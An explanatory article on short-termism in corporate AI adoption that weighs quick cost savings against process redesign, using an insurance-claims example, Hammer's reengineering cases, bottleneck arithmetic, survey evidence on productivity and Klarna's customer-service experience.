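# Short-termism in corporate AI adoption: quick cost savings, process redesign and lasting competitive advantage

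## What are short-termism and process redesign in the adoption of AI?

Short-termism is choosing a smaller gain soon over a later one that is worth more. Business writers have argued about it since at least the 1980s, mostly in relation to research, training and new equipment, and they now accuse companies of it in their use of artificial intelligence. A company can use AI to do its existing work more cheaply, or it can redesign its processes and products around what AI can do, which takes longer and may fail. A common thesis is that managers favour cutting costs because the savings show up quickly, but that only redesign gives a company an advantage that rivals cannot soon copy. The claim about managers' motives and the claim about competition could each be true without the other.

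Concern about short-termism in AI adoption predates today's chatbots. In an essay of about 2018 for the Aspen Institute, a US think tank, Padró warned that the habits that keep spending on workers' training low would carry over to AI. *Artificial Intelligence Is a Golden Opportunity to Start Unwinding Short-Termism* cited a survey by the consultancy Accenture in which only 3 per cent of executives planned to invest substantially in training their staff for AI.

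AI is now common in business. Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,719 people in May and June 2026 for the consulting firm McKinsey's report *The state of AI in 2026*. Nearly nine in ten said that their organisation regularly used AI in at least one part of the business, and 80 per cent said that it made them personally more productive. But only 37 per cent said that it had contributed at all to their organisation's EBIT (earnings before interest and taxes, a measure of operating profit), about the same share as a year earlier.

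About 80 per cent of the organisations wanted efficiency from AI, but far fewer had changed how they worked. McKinsey's "high performers" are the 6 per cent of respondents who attribute at least 5 per cent of EBIT to AI and describe its value as significant. Nearly three-quarters of them reported fundamentally redesigning workflows, compared with one-quarter of other respondents. Combined, these shares imply that slightly over a quarter of all the organisations using AI had done so. The figures are consistent with the thesis but do not establish it, because they are respondents' own descriptions of their employers. The high performers also wanted efficiency about as often as the rest, so wanting savings does not in itself show that a company is short-sighted.

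### Tasks, processes and an insurance claim

A task is one piece of work, such as drafting a letter or checking an invoice. A business process is the whole chain of tasks, decisions and hand-offs that produces a result for a customer. In *The New Industrial Engineering*, Davenport and Short (1990) defined it as "a set of logically-related tasks performed to achieve a defined business outcome", giving the payment of an insurance claim as one example. They added that a process always has a customer, who may work inside the company, and that it normally crosses departments. As a result, often no one is in charge of the whole process. At one manufacturer that Davenport and Short studied, nobody had ever measured the time from a customer's order to delivery. Sales, credit checking and shipping each thought their own part was efficient, but the complete process was long and unwieldy.

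A hypothetical insurance claim illustrates the distinction. A burst pipe ruins a kitchen, and the insurer takes ten working days to pay the household's claim. Writing takes two of those days, as staff summarise the customer's account, draft an assessment and compose the decision letter. Review and approval take another three, while a senior assessor checks the file and a manager signs it off. For the remaining five days, the claim waits in queues between departments.

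The insurer's simplest use of AI is to speed up the writing. An assistant drafts the summary, the assessment and the letter, and a clerk corrects them, so each claim takes fewer hours of clerical work. The reviews, the signature and the queues stay the same, so a claim would still take eight days instead of ten even if the writing were instant. This is a cost-cutting use of AI, in which the company does existing tasks with less labour but leaves the process around them unchanged. McKinsey Quarterly's *Where AI will create value* describes most current applications as tools that accelerate existing work, and cites the software JPMorgan Chase uses to scan transactions for fraud and the cameras BMW uses to inspect cars on the production line.

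Process redesign means changing which tasks exist, their order, who does them and who makes the decisions, to suit what AI can do. The insurer would start by asking why a claim has to go through several departments. It might have AI check the policy and the photographs as soon as they arrive, pay small and clear-cut claims without a manager's signature, and hand every other claim to one person with the authority to settle it. Staff would then have fewer summaries to write, because some departments would no longer receive the file.

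The insurer could also sell something new, such as a policy that promises instant settlement. A new AI-based product is one that the company could not have offered without AI, or could not have offered at a price customers would pay. The insurer would hope to gain revenue from customers who switch to it or pay a higher premium. McKinsey Quarterly gives the example of Harvey, a company that combines generative AI with legal data and workflows to sell services that used to require teams of lawyers. The instant-settlement policy would probably depend on the redesign, because an insurer with five days of queues cannot pay claims instantly.

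The insurer Allianz already uses something close to the redesigned process in Australia, where AI agents, meaning AI systems that plan and carry out several steps of work by themselves, handle claims for food that spoils when a storm cuts off the electricity. Allianz's *When the storm clears, so should the claim queue* describes seven agents, including ones that start the workflow, monitor data security, confirm that the policy covers spoiled food and check whether there was a storm. Allianz's *For People. For Pets. For Trust* reports that claims under 500 Australian dollars now take less than a day to process, down from about seven days, with people still overseeing the outcome. The company also processed 49.7 per cent of its German pet insurance claims in 2025 with no human step. These are Allianz's own figures, and they concern small, simple claims. A claim for a ruined kitchen would be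 harder to handle this way, because there could be a dispute over the builder's estimate.

The label "cost-cutting use" can mislead, because redesign often cuts costs and jobs too, sometimes by far more than doing the old tasks faster would. Redesign differs from cost-cutting use in that it changes the process.

### Hammer's case for starting again

The best-known statement of the idea is *Reengineering Work: Don't Automate, Obliterate* (Hammer, 1990). Michael Hammer, a consultant, argued that US companies had invested heavily in information technology and gained little because they used it to speed up their existing processes. Many of those processes dated from before the computer and contained steps whose only purpose was to cope with a shortage of information. Hammer advised managers to work out what a process is for, discard the rules that no longer serve that purpose, and build a new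 process around what the technology makes possible. He called this reengineering.

Hammer's first case was the Ford department that paid suppliers, which employed more than 500 people in North America. Management hoped that new computer systems would cut that number by about a fifth. Then Ford looked at Mazda, which did the same job with five people. Even allowing for Mazda's smaller size, Ford judged its own department to be five times too big. Its clerks matched 14 items of data across the purchase order, the receiving document and the supplier's invoice, and spent most of their time on cases where the three disagreed. Ford eliminated the invoice rather than giving the clerks better tools for investigating mismatches. Under the new process, a clerk at the loading dock checked each delivery against a database of orders and accepted it or sent it back. The computer matched three items and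 prepared the cheque. Where Ford introduced the change, it needed 75 per cent fewer people.

His second case, Mutual Benefit Life, is close to the insurance example. At this US life insurer, an application went through as many as 30 steps, five departments and 19 people. It typically took five to 25 days, most of them spent passing information between departments. Another insurer estimated that an application spent 22 days in process and received 17 minutes of actual work. Mutual Benefit Life abolished the old job definitions and made one "case manager" responsible for each application from start to finish. An expert system, a program that applies rules drawn from specialists' knowledge, helped the case managers make decisions, and they could consult a senior underwriter or a doctor on difficult cases. The average time fell to between two and five days. The company eliminated 100 field-office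 positions, and its case managers could handle more than twice as many new applications as the company could before.

Hammer drew several principles from such cases. One person should be responsible for an outcome, instead of several people each performing a step. The people who do the work should make the decisions, with controls built into the process. A company should record each piece of information once, where it first arises. Hammer separately argued that companies could not reengineer in small, cautious steps, calling reengineering "an all-or-nothing proposition with an uncertain result".

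His contemporaries were more moderate on that last point. Davenport and Short, who published in the same summer after research in 19 companies, noted that the effort involved limited how much a company could redesign, and that even companies aiming for total redesign began with a few selected processes. They also doubted that cost was a good sole target, because improving speed or quality tended to bring costs into line, while focusing on cost did not bring the other improvements. The method also did not begin in 1990. According to the management magazine strategy+business, it differs little from what W. Edwards Deming, Joseph Juran and other management thinkers had taught earlier.

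Hammer's evidence is limited. He was a consultant who advised on such projects, and the cases he chose are successes. His article includes no count of failures and no figures for what the changes cost. Many companies took up reengineering in the 1990s, and many of their projects went badly.

Hammer described what the changes required of employees. At Ford, clerks on the loading dock had to learn to use computer terminals and to decide for themselves whether to accept goods. Mutual Benefit Life's job-rating scheme had no place for an employee with a great deal of responsibility but no subordinates, so the company had to devise new ratings and pay policies, and it began to revise recruitment, training and promotion. Economists call spending of this kind intangible investment, which includes spending on training, reorganisation, data and software. It builds future capacity but mostly appears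 in the accounts as a current cost. A new factory counts as an asset, so its cost is spread over many years of profit figures, whereas spending six months teaching claims staff to settle cases alone lowers profit in those six months.

Such spending is often a complement to technology, meaning that it makes the technology more valuable. For example, an expert system is worth more to a company whose staff have the training and authority to act on its advice.

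### When a quick saving counts as short-termism

Short-termism, in the strict sense, means choosing a smaller early gain over a later one that is worth more to the company's owners at the time of the decision, after allowing for risk and for the cost of capital, which is the return investors could earn elsewhere at similar risk. People often use the term more loosely for any preference for fast results. Laverty's (1996) review of the debate, *Economic "short-termism"*, started from the dilemma that, in many crucial decisions, the most desirable course over the long run is not the best one in the short term.

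Whether it is short-termist to choose a quick saving over a redesign depends on the redesign's chance of success, as some invented figures show. Suppose that the insurer can afford only one AI project, and that both candidates cost the same to start. The drafting assistant will almost certainly save $1 million, one year from now. The redesign will bring in $2 million four years from now if it works, and nothing if it fails. With a cost of capital of 10 per cent a year, the assistant is worth 1 ÷ 1.1, or about $0.91 million, today. If the redesign has a 70 per cent chance of success, it is worth 0.7 × 2 ÷ 1.1⁴, or about $0.96 million, and choosing the assistant is short-termist. At a 60 per cent chance, the redesign is worth only $0.82 million, and the assistant is the better choice. The two projects are worth the same when the redesign's chance of success is about two in three. Outsiders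 seldom know a company's odds that precisely, which is one reason why short-termism is hard to prove.

Unlike the insurer in the example, real companies may also not have to choose between a quick saving and process redesign. If the insurer could take the saving this year and redesign the process next year at no loss, the saving would not displace the redesign and might even pay for it. Companies also differ in their growth prospects. A column on VoxEU, a site where economists summarise their research, describes a model in which firms with poor growth prospects are right to invest less for the long term. Copying the long-term approach of fast-growing firms would gain them less and could even destroy value.

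Some use a looser definition. FCLTGlobal, an organisation that promotes long-term investing, writes that a company can use its "AI efficiency dividend" to reward executives, pay shareholders or reinvest in training, research and new products, and it warns against the first two. Under the strict definition, paying the savings to shareholders is short-termist only if the company had a better use for the money.

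### Lasting advantage and four positions

Even a large gain that is worth waiting for may not give a company a lasting competitive advantage. Such an advantage means profits or growth above rivals' that persist after the rivals have tried to copy their source. In MIT Sloan Management Review's *Why AI Will Not Provide Sustainable Competitive Advantage*, David Wingate, Barclay Burns and Jay Barney write that it must be valuable, unique to the company, and impossible for others to imitate. A drafting assistant that the insurer buys from a software firm meets only the first condition, since any competitor can buy it as well. It is less clear whether a redesigned claims process would meet all three.

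Four positions recur in the dispute over what companies should do. They can overlap, because some concern the order of the steps and others how much companies could gain.

- Take savings first: Melissa Webster and George Westerman of the MIT Sloan School of Management, whose research Stackpole summarises in *How organizations can achieve big value with smaller AI efforts*, favour starting with small, low-risk uses of AI that build the skills for larger changes.
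- Redesign first: McKinsey Quarterly holds that competition hands most efficiency gains to customers, so that companies should look for value in new offerings and business models, and in the redesigned processes that support them.
- AI gives nobody a lasting advantage: Wingate, Burns and Barney expect every company to have access to much the same AI, and therefore look for lasting differences in human creativity and relationships.
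- Better AI will make redesign easy: Ethan Mollick, in his newsletter One Useful Thing, suggested in July 2025 that companies might soon need only to define good output and let AI agents find their own way to it, though he allowed that organisations might prove too messy for that.

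## Why do faster tasks often leave a company's results unchanged?

A faster task improves a company's results only if the process around it also finishes sooner or needs less labour, and the company then turns the freed time into lower spending or higher sales. Some of the gain can be lost at each step, which would help to explain why far more people in the survey by Tinkoff and colleagues called themselves more productive than saw any effect on their employer's profit.

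### The bottleneck formula

How much a process speeds up depends on how much of its time the faster part takes:

overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Here p is the share of the original time that the improvement affects, and s is how many times faster that part becomes. The unaffected part still takes 1 − p of the original time, and the faster part now takes p/s. Computer engineers call this Amdahl's law, after the computer designer Gene Amdahl, who argued in 1967 that extra processors speed up only the parts of a program that several processors can share.

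In the burst-pipe claim, writing takes two of the ten days, so p is 0.2. If a drafting assistant halves the writing time, the overall speed-up is 1 / (0.8 + 0.1), or about 1.11, and the claim takes nine days. An assistant that wrote ten times as fast as the clerks would cut the total to 8.2 days. Even if the writing took no time, the speed-up would be only 1 / 0.8, or 1.25.

| | Writing | Review and approval | Waiting | Total days |
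|---|---|---|---|---|
| Today | 2 | 3 | 5 | 10 |
| Writing takes half as long | 1 | 3 | 5 | 9 |
| Writing takes no time | 0 | 3 | 5 | 8 |
| Redesigned process | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |

The last row shows a hypothetical redesign that leaves one day each for writing, review and waiting. The claim then takes three days instead of ten, so the process is 3.3 times as fast. Writing takes as long as it did with the assistant that halved it, and six of the seven days saved come from review and waiting.

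The formula treats the other steps as fixed, but in practice they change when one step speeds up. Suppose clerks can write up 40 claims a day, assessors can review 50, and plenty of claims are coming in. Doubling the clerks' speed raises output only to 50 a day, and unreviewed files pile up, so each file waits longer than before. AI can also add work to the next step. If the senior assessor needs an extra day to check machine-drafted assessments, that cancels out the day saved on writing.

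In the European Central Bank's June 2026 survey of consumers, 56 per cent of euro-area workers who used AI said they completed more work. Among those whose output had not risen, the most common reason was extra time spent reviewing, according to EconoTimes' *Euro Area AI Users Report Completing More Work as Reviews Limit Gains* (2026).

### Days, hours and money

The ten days are elapsed time, which is what the customer cares about. The payroll cost of a claim depends on hours of paid work, and either can fall without the other. Suppose the claim takes four hours of writing and one hour of review and approval, and the file spends the rest of the ten days in a queue or in-tray. Halving the writing time cuts the labour from five hours to three, or by 40 per cent, but the household gets its money only one day sooner. The formula still holds, but p is now 0.8, because writing makes up most of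 the labour and little of the delay. An insurer that eliminated the five days of queues and changed nothing else would halve the elapsed time but save no wages.

So whether AI has worked at the insurer depends partly on which of these the company set out to improve. Using AI to cut costs can reduce payroll costs while customers barely notice a change.

Because the insurer pays its clerks by the month, the two saved hours do not lower its costs by themselves. It saves or earns money only if it employs fewer clerks, leaves vacancies unfilled or gives the freed time to work that customers will pay for. This is hard when the savings are small and spread across many departments. If AI saves half an hour a day for each of 50 people in ten departments, the total is 25 hours a day, or about three full-time jobs, but no single department saves enough time to cut a job. The insurer also cannot fill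 the time with more claims, because the number of claims depends on how many customers have burst pipes. A company with unmet demand for its product can use the spare hours to produce and sell more.

### Point solutions and chains of tasks

In the formula, the process is fixed. Two groups of economists have tried to explain why a company cannot speed up a whole process by improving one task at a time.

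In *Power and Prediction* (2022), Ajay Agrawal, Joshua Gans and Avi Goldfarb distinguish point solutions from system solutions. A company can adopt a point solution, such as the insurer's drafting assistant, without changing anything else. A system solution is useful only if the company also changes other tasks that depend on the one AI improves. They regard AI mainly as a means of prediction, which they define as filling in missing information, such as whether a claim is likely to be fraudulent. Like Hammer, they see many of a company's rules as ways of coping without that information. An insurer that cannot tell good claims from bad ones has a manager sign off on all of them, and over time it builds departments, staffing plans and job descriptions around that rule. Better prediction helps most where it lets the company drop the rule, but dropping it disrupts the work of everyone who relies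 on it.

The three economists model this problem formally in *AI Adoption and System-Wide Change* (2021). AI makes decisions more variable because it fits each one to the circumstances. This improves the decision itself but makes it harder for others to coordinate with it. If the insurer let AI send simple claims straight to payment, for example, the payments team would face busy and quiet days that it could not plan for, and the assessors would see only difficult files. A company can respond by making its parts more independent of one another, but it then loses whatever it gained from their working closely together. Or it can invest in coordination, in which case AI may be worth more across the whole organisation than in any one task.

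A point solution can still be a good investment when the decision it improves is largely independent of other work. Deciding whether to query a card payment is one example, where a company can get most of the gain with little change elsewhere. The theory also does not estimate the cost of coordination, which could exceed the benefit in a particular company.

*Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (2026), by Mert Demirer, John Horton and colleagues, examines the hand-offs between people and AI. It treats production as a sequence of steps. A person can do a step by hand, do it with AI's help and check the result, or leave it to AI as part of a "chain", an unbroken run of steps in which a person checks only the final output.

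To illustrate with invented figures, suppose the insurer's clerk needs 20 minutes each to write a summary, an assessment and a letter. AI can draft each one almost instantly, but instructing it and checking the draft take 15 minutes per document. Using AI on each document separately cuts the hour of work to 45 minutes. If the clerk has AI draft all three together and spends 25 minutes checking the final letter against the file, the work takes 25 minutes. The AI is the same in both cases, and the extra time saved comes from skipping the checks in between.

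Whether a company should give a step to AI therefore depends on the steps next to it. If AI does the steps before and after well, it can be worth letting AI do the middle one too, even if a person would do it better, because using a person there would add two hand-offs. Likewise, a step that AI could do well may not be worth giving to it when people do the steps on either side. So companies whose AI-suited steps are scattered through a process would gain little until they reordered the work.

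Errors limit how many steps AI can usefully carry out in a row. If it gets each step right 95 per cent of the time, and the errors are independent, it will get three steps in a row right 86 per cent of the time and ten in a row only 60 per cent. At 99 per cent a step, it will get ten in a row right 90 per cent of the time. A modest improvement in reliability can therefore make longer sequences worthwhile, so gains may come in jumps.

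Demirer, Horton and colleagues also found this pattern in data on how people use AI. The steps people hand over to AI tend to be next to each other, and people hand over less in jobs where the suitable steps are scattered. This fits the theory, but neighbouring steps also tend to be alike, so clustering alone is not strong evidence that saving checks is the cause.

### What happened when programmers sped up

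Some of the best evidence comes from programming, because developers' tools record every change they make. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) found that AI raised coding activity by as much as 180 per cent, but releases of finished software to users by only 30 per cent. Downloads did not rise to match, according to the MIT Sloan School of Management's account of the research, *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026).

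If coding became 2.8 times as fast and releases came 1.3 times as fast, then by the bottleneck formula coding would have made up roughly a third of the work behind a release, or slightly more, with design, testing, review and coordination making up the rest. The true share could be quite different, because 2.8 times reflects a 180 per cent increase, which is the top of a range, and some of the extra code may never have gone into a release.

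One company's experience shows where the extra work can get stuck. In June 2025, the technology chief of a mid-sized business software firm set its engineers the goal of doubling their productivity with AI within twelve months, measured by merged pull requests per engineer. A pull request is a proposed change to a program's code, which colleagues normally review before merging it into the product. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests at the company between January 2024 and April 2026.

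In the tenth month, the company reached its goal of doubling pull requests per developer. The average active developer wrote 21.2 a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026. The median pull request also grew from 35 lines to 61, so developers had not just split the same work into smaller pieces.

AI's share of the rise is less certain. He and colleagues compared the change in each developer's output after starting to use AI with the change over the same months among colleagues whose AI use stayed the same. Output rose by about 12 per cent when a developer started and kept rising with use, to roughly 1.5 times its earlier level. The rest of the increase occurred among all the developers at once in early 2026. AI may or may not have caused it, so AI's total effect was to multiply output by somewhere between 1.5 and 2.1. Developers also chose when to start. Two alternative methods gave much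 smaller estimates of the effect of starting, which were not statistically significant by the usual standard, though He and colleagues argue that such methods understate an effect that grows with use.

The company's pull requests tripled while the number of people reviewing them grew by half, so each reviewer's load doubled. Pull requests that the company labelled as AI-written took about 20 per cent longer to go from first human review to merging than others of similar size. The company kept up mainly by using AI to review code. The share of pull requests reviewed by AI rose from about 19 to 84 per cent, while the share reviewed by a person fell from 89 to 68 per cent. The share on which a person wrote a comment fell from 39 to 21 per cent.

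This amounts to a small process redesign, because it changed who decides whether code is good enough. Without that change, writing code faster would probably have produced a longer queue.

The share of changes that developers later reverted, or undid, stayed flat or fell slightly, so quality did not visibly suffer. But developers revert only changes whose faults they notice soon, and code that is hard to maintain may cause trouble years later. He and colleagues also had no measure of what the extra code was worth to the company. Spending on one AI coding tool rose from $42 to $856 per developer per month between July 2025 and April 2026, and spending per pull request rose more than tenfold.

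The company was also close to a best case, with no limit on AI spending and a lot of new code. Adopting AI raised output by 44 per cent in parts of the codebase created since 2022, but by a statistically insignificant 12 per cent in older parts. He and his colleagues think such differences may explain why earlier studies disagreed. In controlled experiments, developers finished isolated tasks 21 to 56 per cent faster with AI, while in one field study, experienced developers working on mature open-source code were 19 per cent slower with it. In some settings, then, AI may not have sped up the task itself, so there would have been no gain to lose at a bottleneck.

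### What companies report

Most companies say that AI has so far changed little. For *Firm Data on AI*, Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) surveyed executives at nearly 6,000 firms in the United States, the United Kingdom, Germany and Australia between November 2025 and January 2026. Central banks ran the surveys in the first three countries, which helped to recruit chief executives and finance directors rather than paid online respondents. On average, 69 per cent of the firms used some form of AI. Yet 89 per cent of the executives said it had not affected productivity over the previous three years, and more than 90 per cent said it had not affected employment.

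Productivity here means sales per employee. Executives chose one of five answers, ranging from a fall of more than 5 per cent to a rise of more than 5 per cent. Yotzov and colleagues counted each small change as 2.5 per cent and each large one as 7.5 per cent, which gave an average gain of 0.29 per cent over three years. Only about 11 per cent of firms reported any effect, and the average gain among them works out at about 2.6 per cent. Among UK firms, those in information and communications reported the largest gain, at 0.8 per cent. The average effect on employment was close to zero.

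The same executives expected much larger effects over the following three years, with productivity rising by 1.4 per cent and employment falling by 0.7 per cent on average. UK firms that foresaw job losses expected about two-thirds of the reduction to come from hiring fewer people. The executives have a good record of forecasting their own sales and staff numbers a year ahead, but the effects of a changing technology are harder to forecast. US employees, who answered the same questions, expected AI to raise employment at their firms by 0.5 per cent.

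Firms in the same UK panel have since raised their estimate of AI's contribution to their productivity from below 0.3 per cent to around 0.5 per cent over three years. Heaton (2026) reports the newer figure in *Half a per cent in three years*, citing the Bank of England's November *Monetary Policy Report* (2026). UK firms had predicted a gain of 1.9 per cent over three years, which they will miss unless the pace picks up.

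Official US data show a similar pattern for jobs. In a Census Bureau survey covering November 2025 to February 2026, 95.7 per cent of businesses said that AI had not changed their total employment in the previous six months, 2.3 per cent said AI had increased it and 2.0 per cent said AI had reduced it. *AI and Employment* (Tabarrok, 2026) points out that the answers were much the same two years earlier, when far fewer firms used AI. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026), a review by Federal Reserve Board staff, judges AI's effect on US productivity growth to be small so far and thinks the recent pickup mostly had causes older than generative AI.

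### Recent adoption, poor measurement and shallow use

None of these surveys included a question about where the gains went, so the small effects do not prove that bottlenecks are the cause. The measured effects could also be small because companies adopted AI too recently, because the surveys miss some of its effects, or because people use it too little.

Much adoption is recent. The share of Canadian businesses using AI to produce goods or services rose from 6.1 per cent in the second quarter of 2024 to 19.2 per cent two years later, according to official figures cited in *Does the AI Productivity Dividend Diminish?* (Agyekum, 2026). Revenue can also take time to follow. Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026) surveyed 734 corporate executives and found a productivity paradox like those of earlier technologies, which they thought was likely due to delayed revenue. Some economists expect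 measured performance to fall before it rises, a pattern they call the productivity J-curve.

South Korean data count against the idea that time alone is enough for AI to raise productivity. *How many Years Does It Take for AI Adopting Firms to Realize* (Nam, 2025), a preliminary study by a Bank of Korea economist, used a government survey that has asked companies about AI since 2017. Firms with AI produced 35 per cent more per worker than firms without it, but the gap became statistically insignificant once Nam allowed for differences such as size, age and industry. Productive firms may simply have been more likely to adopt AI. Nam also followed firms from the year they adopted AI and found no significant effect on productivity for up to five years.

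Nam suggests that the firms did not keep up the supporting investment that AI needed. They spent more on research and entered more new lines of business straight after adopting AI, but these increases faded within two or three years. He also suggests that AI may have sped up tasks that made up only a small share of each firm's work, which is the bottleneck argument again. His data end in 2023, so they mostly concern older kinds of AI, and today's systems can do many more tasks. Still, those firms had more time to adapt than newer adopters have had, and the extra time did not measurably help them.

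Measurement problems may hide some of the gains from AI, but they are a weaker explanation than they may seem. Estimates of how many companies use AI vary widely. Yotzov and colleagues put the US share at 78 per cent, while the Census Bureau put it at 18 per cent at about the same time. The surveys cover different firms and define AI differently. An executive whose company gained half a per cent might also reasonably answer "no impact". Sales per employee does not capture some benefits. An insurer that used AI to replace an outside law firm would save money without changing its sales or staff, and a clearer decision letter would not show up unless it won customers. Nam reports, for example, that Chang (2025), using the same Korean government survey, found that AI had no effect on productivity but a positive effect on profitability. Even so, it is hard to see how nine executives in ten could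 miss a large gain.

The evidence for shallow use is stronger. Executives in the survey by Yotzov and colleagues used AI for an average of 1.5 hours a week, and US employees for about 1.8. *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026), which uses a national survey of US workers, found that people use AI across a wide range of occupations and tasks, but that in most of them fewer than half of workers do. Baslandze and colleagues describe adoption at most firms as shallow and consisting mainly of subscriptions. At the company that He and colleagues studied, the heaviest quarter of users roughly tripled their output while light users gained nothing, although more productive developers may have chosen to use AI more.

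At least some companies are quickly making heavier use of AI. *How Organizations Use AI* (Chatterji, Holtz and colleagues, 2026), a study by OpenAI staff and contractors, measured the text that ChatGPT produced for enterprise customers. The amount grew sevenfold between June 2025 and March 2026, and about fourfold among organisations that already had the product at the start. OpenAI has an obvious interest in such figures, and the volume of text doesn't measure its value. Chatterji and colleagues concluded that firms were still learning how to fit AI into their workflows.

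Shallow use of AI limits the gains, but the reported gains are even smaller than that use would suggest. Suppose that a US employee gets a quarter more done in the 1.8 hours a week they spend using AI than they would without it, which is near the bottom of the range from the coding experiments. That would add about 27 minutes' worth of work to a 40-hour week, or 1.1 per cent. US executives reported a productivity gain of less than 0.3 per cent. Part of the difference could be because executives rounded down, or because people used AI less in the earlier part of the three years. The rest would be time that AI saved but that didn't lead to extra sales or a smaller payroll.

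## What do companies gain and lose when they use AI mainly to cut costs?

The most direct way for a company to turn the hours that AI saves into profit is to employ fewer people. It can measure the saving within months, but it may lose service quality, as well as knowledge that it later has to buy back. Whether this is worthwhile depends heavily on how much cheaper the AI is than the people it replaces, and on whether the company cuts jobs before or after confirming that the AI can do the work.

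### The case for taking savings first

Cost savings from AI are easy to check. An insurer knows what it pays its clerks per claim, so six months after buying a drafting assistant it can tell whether that cost has fallen, and cancel the subscription if it hasn't. A redesigned process is harder to judge because it changes speed, quality and staffing at once, and managers may argue for years about whether it was worth the money. The assistant is also less risky, because the old process keeps running if the assistant fails, whereas a failed redesign may leave the insurer unable to settle claims.

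A company can learn from a small project whether a large one would work. Suppose, for illustration, that a redesign costs $1 million and has a 60 per cent chance of producing benefits worth $2 million, with nothing if it fails. Starting now is worth 0.6 × 2 − 1, or $0.2 million on average. Suppose instead that the insurer first uses the drafting assistant for a year and learns whether its data and staff are good enough for the redesign to succeed. It then goes ahead only if they are, which avoids paying for a redesign that would fail. With a cost of capital of 10 per cent, waiting is worth 0.6 × (2 − 1) ÷ 1.1, or about $0.55 million on average, plus whatever the assistant saves.

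But if the company learns nothing about the redesign from using the assistant, the year's delay only shrinks $0.2 million to $0.18 million and gives rivals time to get ahead. The argument therefore depends on whether small projects teach companies what they need for large ones. Webster and Westerman, the MIT researchers who favour starting small, think they do. That seems likely for skills such as checking AI's work or cleaning up data, but less likely for deciding who should have the authority to settle a claim, because that question never comes up when a company uses a drafting assistant.

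Early savings can also pay for later change. The research and advisory company Gartner (2026) advised finance chiefs to treat AI as a portfolio of routine productivity gains, targeted process improvements and a few larger bets, and to drop weak ideas early.

In some markets, low prices win customers. If households buy home insurance mainly by comparing prices, a slightly lower premium can decide the sale. An insurer whose rivals use AI to cut their costs and prices may have to do the same to keep its customers, so refusing would not be far-sighted, even if none of the insurers gains a lasting advantage.

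### What companies have saved so far

The best evidence comes from customer service, where companies log every call and chat. Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond found that an AI assistant raised support agents' productivity by 14 per cent on average and by 34 per cent among the least experienced (cited in Catrinescu, 2026, *The Capability Transfer*). At the average gain, about 88 agents can do the work of 100. An employer with 100 agents that pays each $50,000 could therefore save about $600,000 a year by not replacing the next 12 who leave.

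Gartner (2026) surveyed 321 customer service leaders in October 2025 and found that only 20 per cent had reduced the number of agents because of AI. Most reported steady staffing while serving more customers. This saves a growing company the cost of hiring more agents, but the saving does not appear in its accounts as a fall in costs.

Evidence of money saved in back-office work is thinner. Allianz, for example, reports its claims results in days and in the share of claims with no human step, not in euros or dollars. Even so, 70 per cent of the 150 finance executives Gartner surveyed in August 2026 expected AI to reduce headcount in selling, general and administrative work, which covers sales staff, finance, human resources and other overheads (Gibson, 2026, *Enterprises risk undermining AI returns*).

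Gartner found that only 3 per cent of organisations had achieved their "desired cost savings" through productivity gains, and that more than a third of AI projects had run over budget (Kelly, 2026, *Organizations will not generate cost savings from AI at this point*). The article's headline overstates the first finding by implying that only 3 per cent recorded any savings. A company that hoped to save $10 million and saved $6 million would have recorded savings but would not be among the 3 per cent.

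### So-so automation

A company can replace many workers with AI and save very little. The economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo explained why in *Automation and New Tasks* (2019). Automation takes tasks away from workers (the displacement effect), but it also lowers costs, which can raise demand for the work that people still do (the productivity effect). Displacement depends on how many tasks the machine takes over, while the productivity effect depends on how much cheaper the machine is than the worker. Acemoglu and Restrepo use the term "so-so" for technologies that are only just good enough to be worth adopting. These cause just as much displacement, but their productivity effect is close to zero.

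Suppose an insurer employs 40 clerks at $50,000 each to handle 100,000 routine claims a year, or $20 a claim. The insurer's total costs are $50 million. An AI service could take over all of this work, and the table compares two possible prices for the service.

| | Clerks | AI at $19 a claim | AI at $5 a claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly cost of the claims | $2.0 million | $1.9 million | $0.5 million |
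| Jobs lost | 0 | 40 | 40 |
| Yearly saving | none | $0.1 million | $1.5 million |
| Saving as a share of total costs | none | 0.2% | 3% |

The same 40 people lose their jobs at either price, but the insurer saves $1.5 million with the cheaper AI and $0.1 million with the more expensive one. It could use the larger saving to lower premiums or hire people for other work, but could do little with the smaller one. Sales per employee, the measure in many company surveys, would rise equally in both cases because it excludes what the insurer pays for the AI. Total factor productivity, which is output relative to all inputs, would rise by about 3 per cent with the cheaper AI and 0.2 per cent with the more expensive one.

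A small margin also leaves little room for mistakes. If severance costs $10,000 per clerk, the insurer needs four years to recover it with the $19 service and about three months with the $5 one. Rehiring two clerks would wipe out the saving from the $19 service, but with the $5 service the insurer could rehire 29 and still save money.

So-so automation is mainly a concern for workers and the wider economy. The insurer's owners gain from any real saving, however small, so choosing it is short-termist only if it displaces something better. AI that saves little today may also save a lot next year if it gets cheaper or better. Outsiders can rarely tell whether a company's AI saves a little or a lot, because companies are much more willing to disclose how much work it does than what they pay for it.

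### Klarna's partial retreat

Klarna, a Swedish company that lets shoppers pay later or in instalments, made some of the boldest early claims about AI. In February 2024 it announced that an assistant built with OpenAI was handling two-thirds of its customer service chats and doing the work of 700 full-time agents. Fortune (2024) reported that the average conversation took two minutes instead of 11 and that repeat inquiries fell by 25 per cent. Klarna expected the assistant to improve that year's profit by $40 million. By then the company had stopped hiring anyone except engineers. Fortune (2024) reported in December that its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, had won staff over by promising them part of the gains through faster pay rises.

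In 2025 Siemiatkowski conceded that Klarna had put too much weight on cost and that quality had suffered, according to IBTimes UK's *Klarna Slashed 40% of its Staff for AI*. The company began recruiting human agents again and promised customers that they could always speak to a person. The AI assistant was still handling about two-thirds of inquiries, according to Outsource Accelerator's *Klarna reverses AI-only customer service, rehires human agents*. That was the same share as at its launch, although many headlines presented the change as the failure of Klarna's AI strategy.

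That November, Siemiatkowski told investors that the assistant was doing the work of 853 agents and had saved $60 million, the trade publication CX Dive reported. So Klarna kept most of the automation but gave up trying to handle the rest of the work, presumably the less routine problems, without people.

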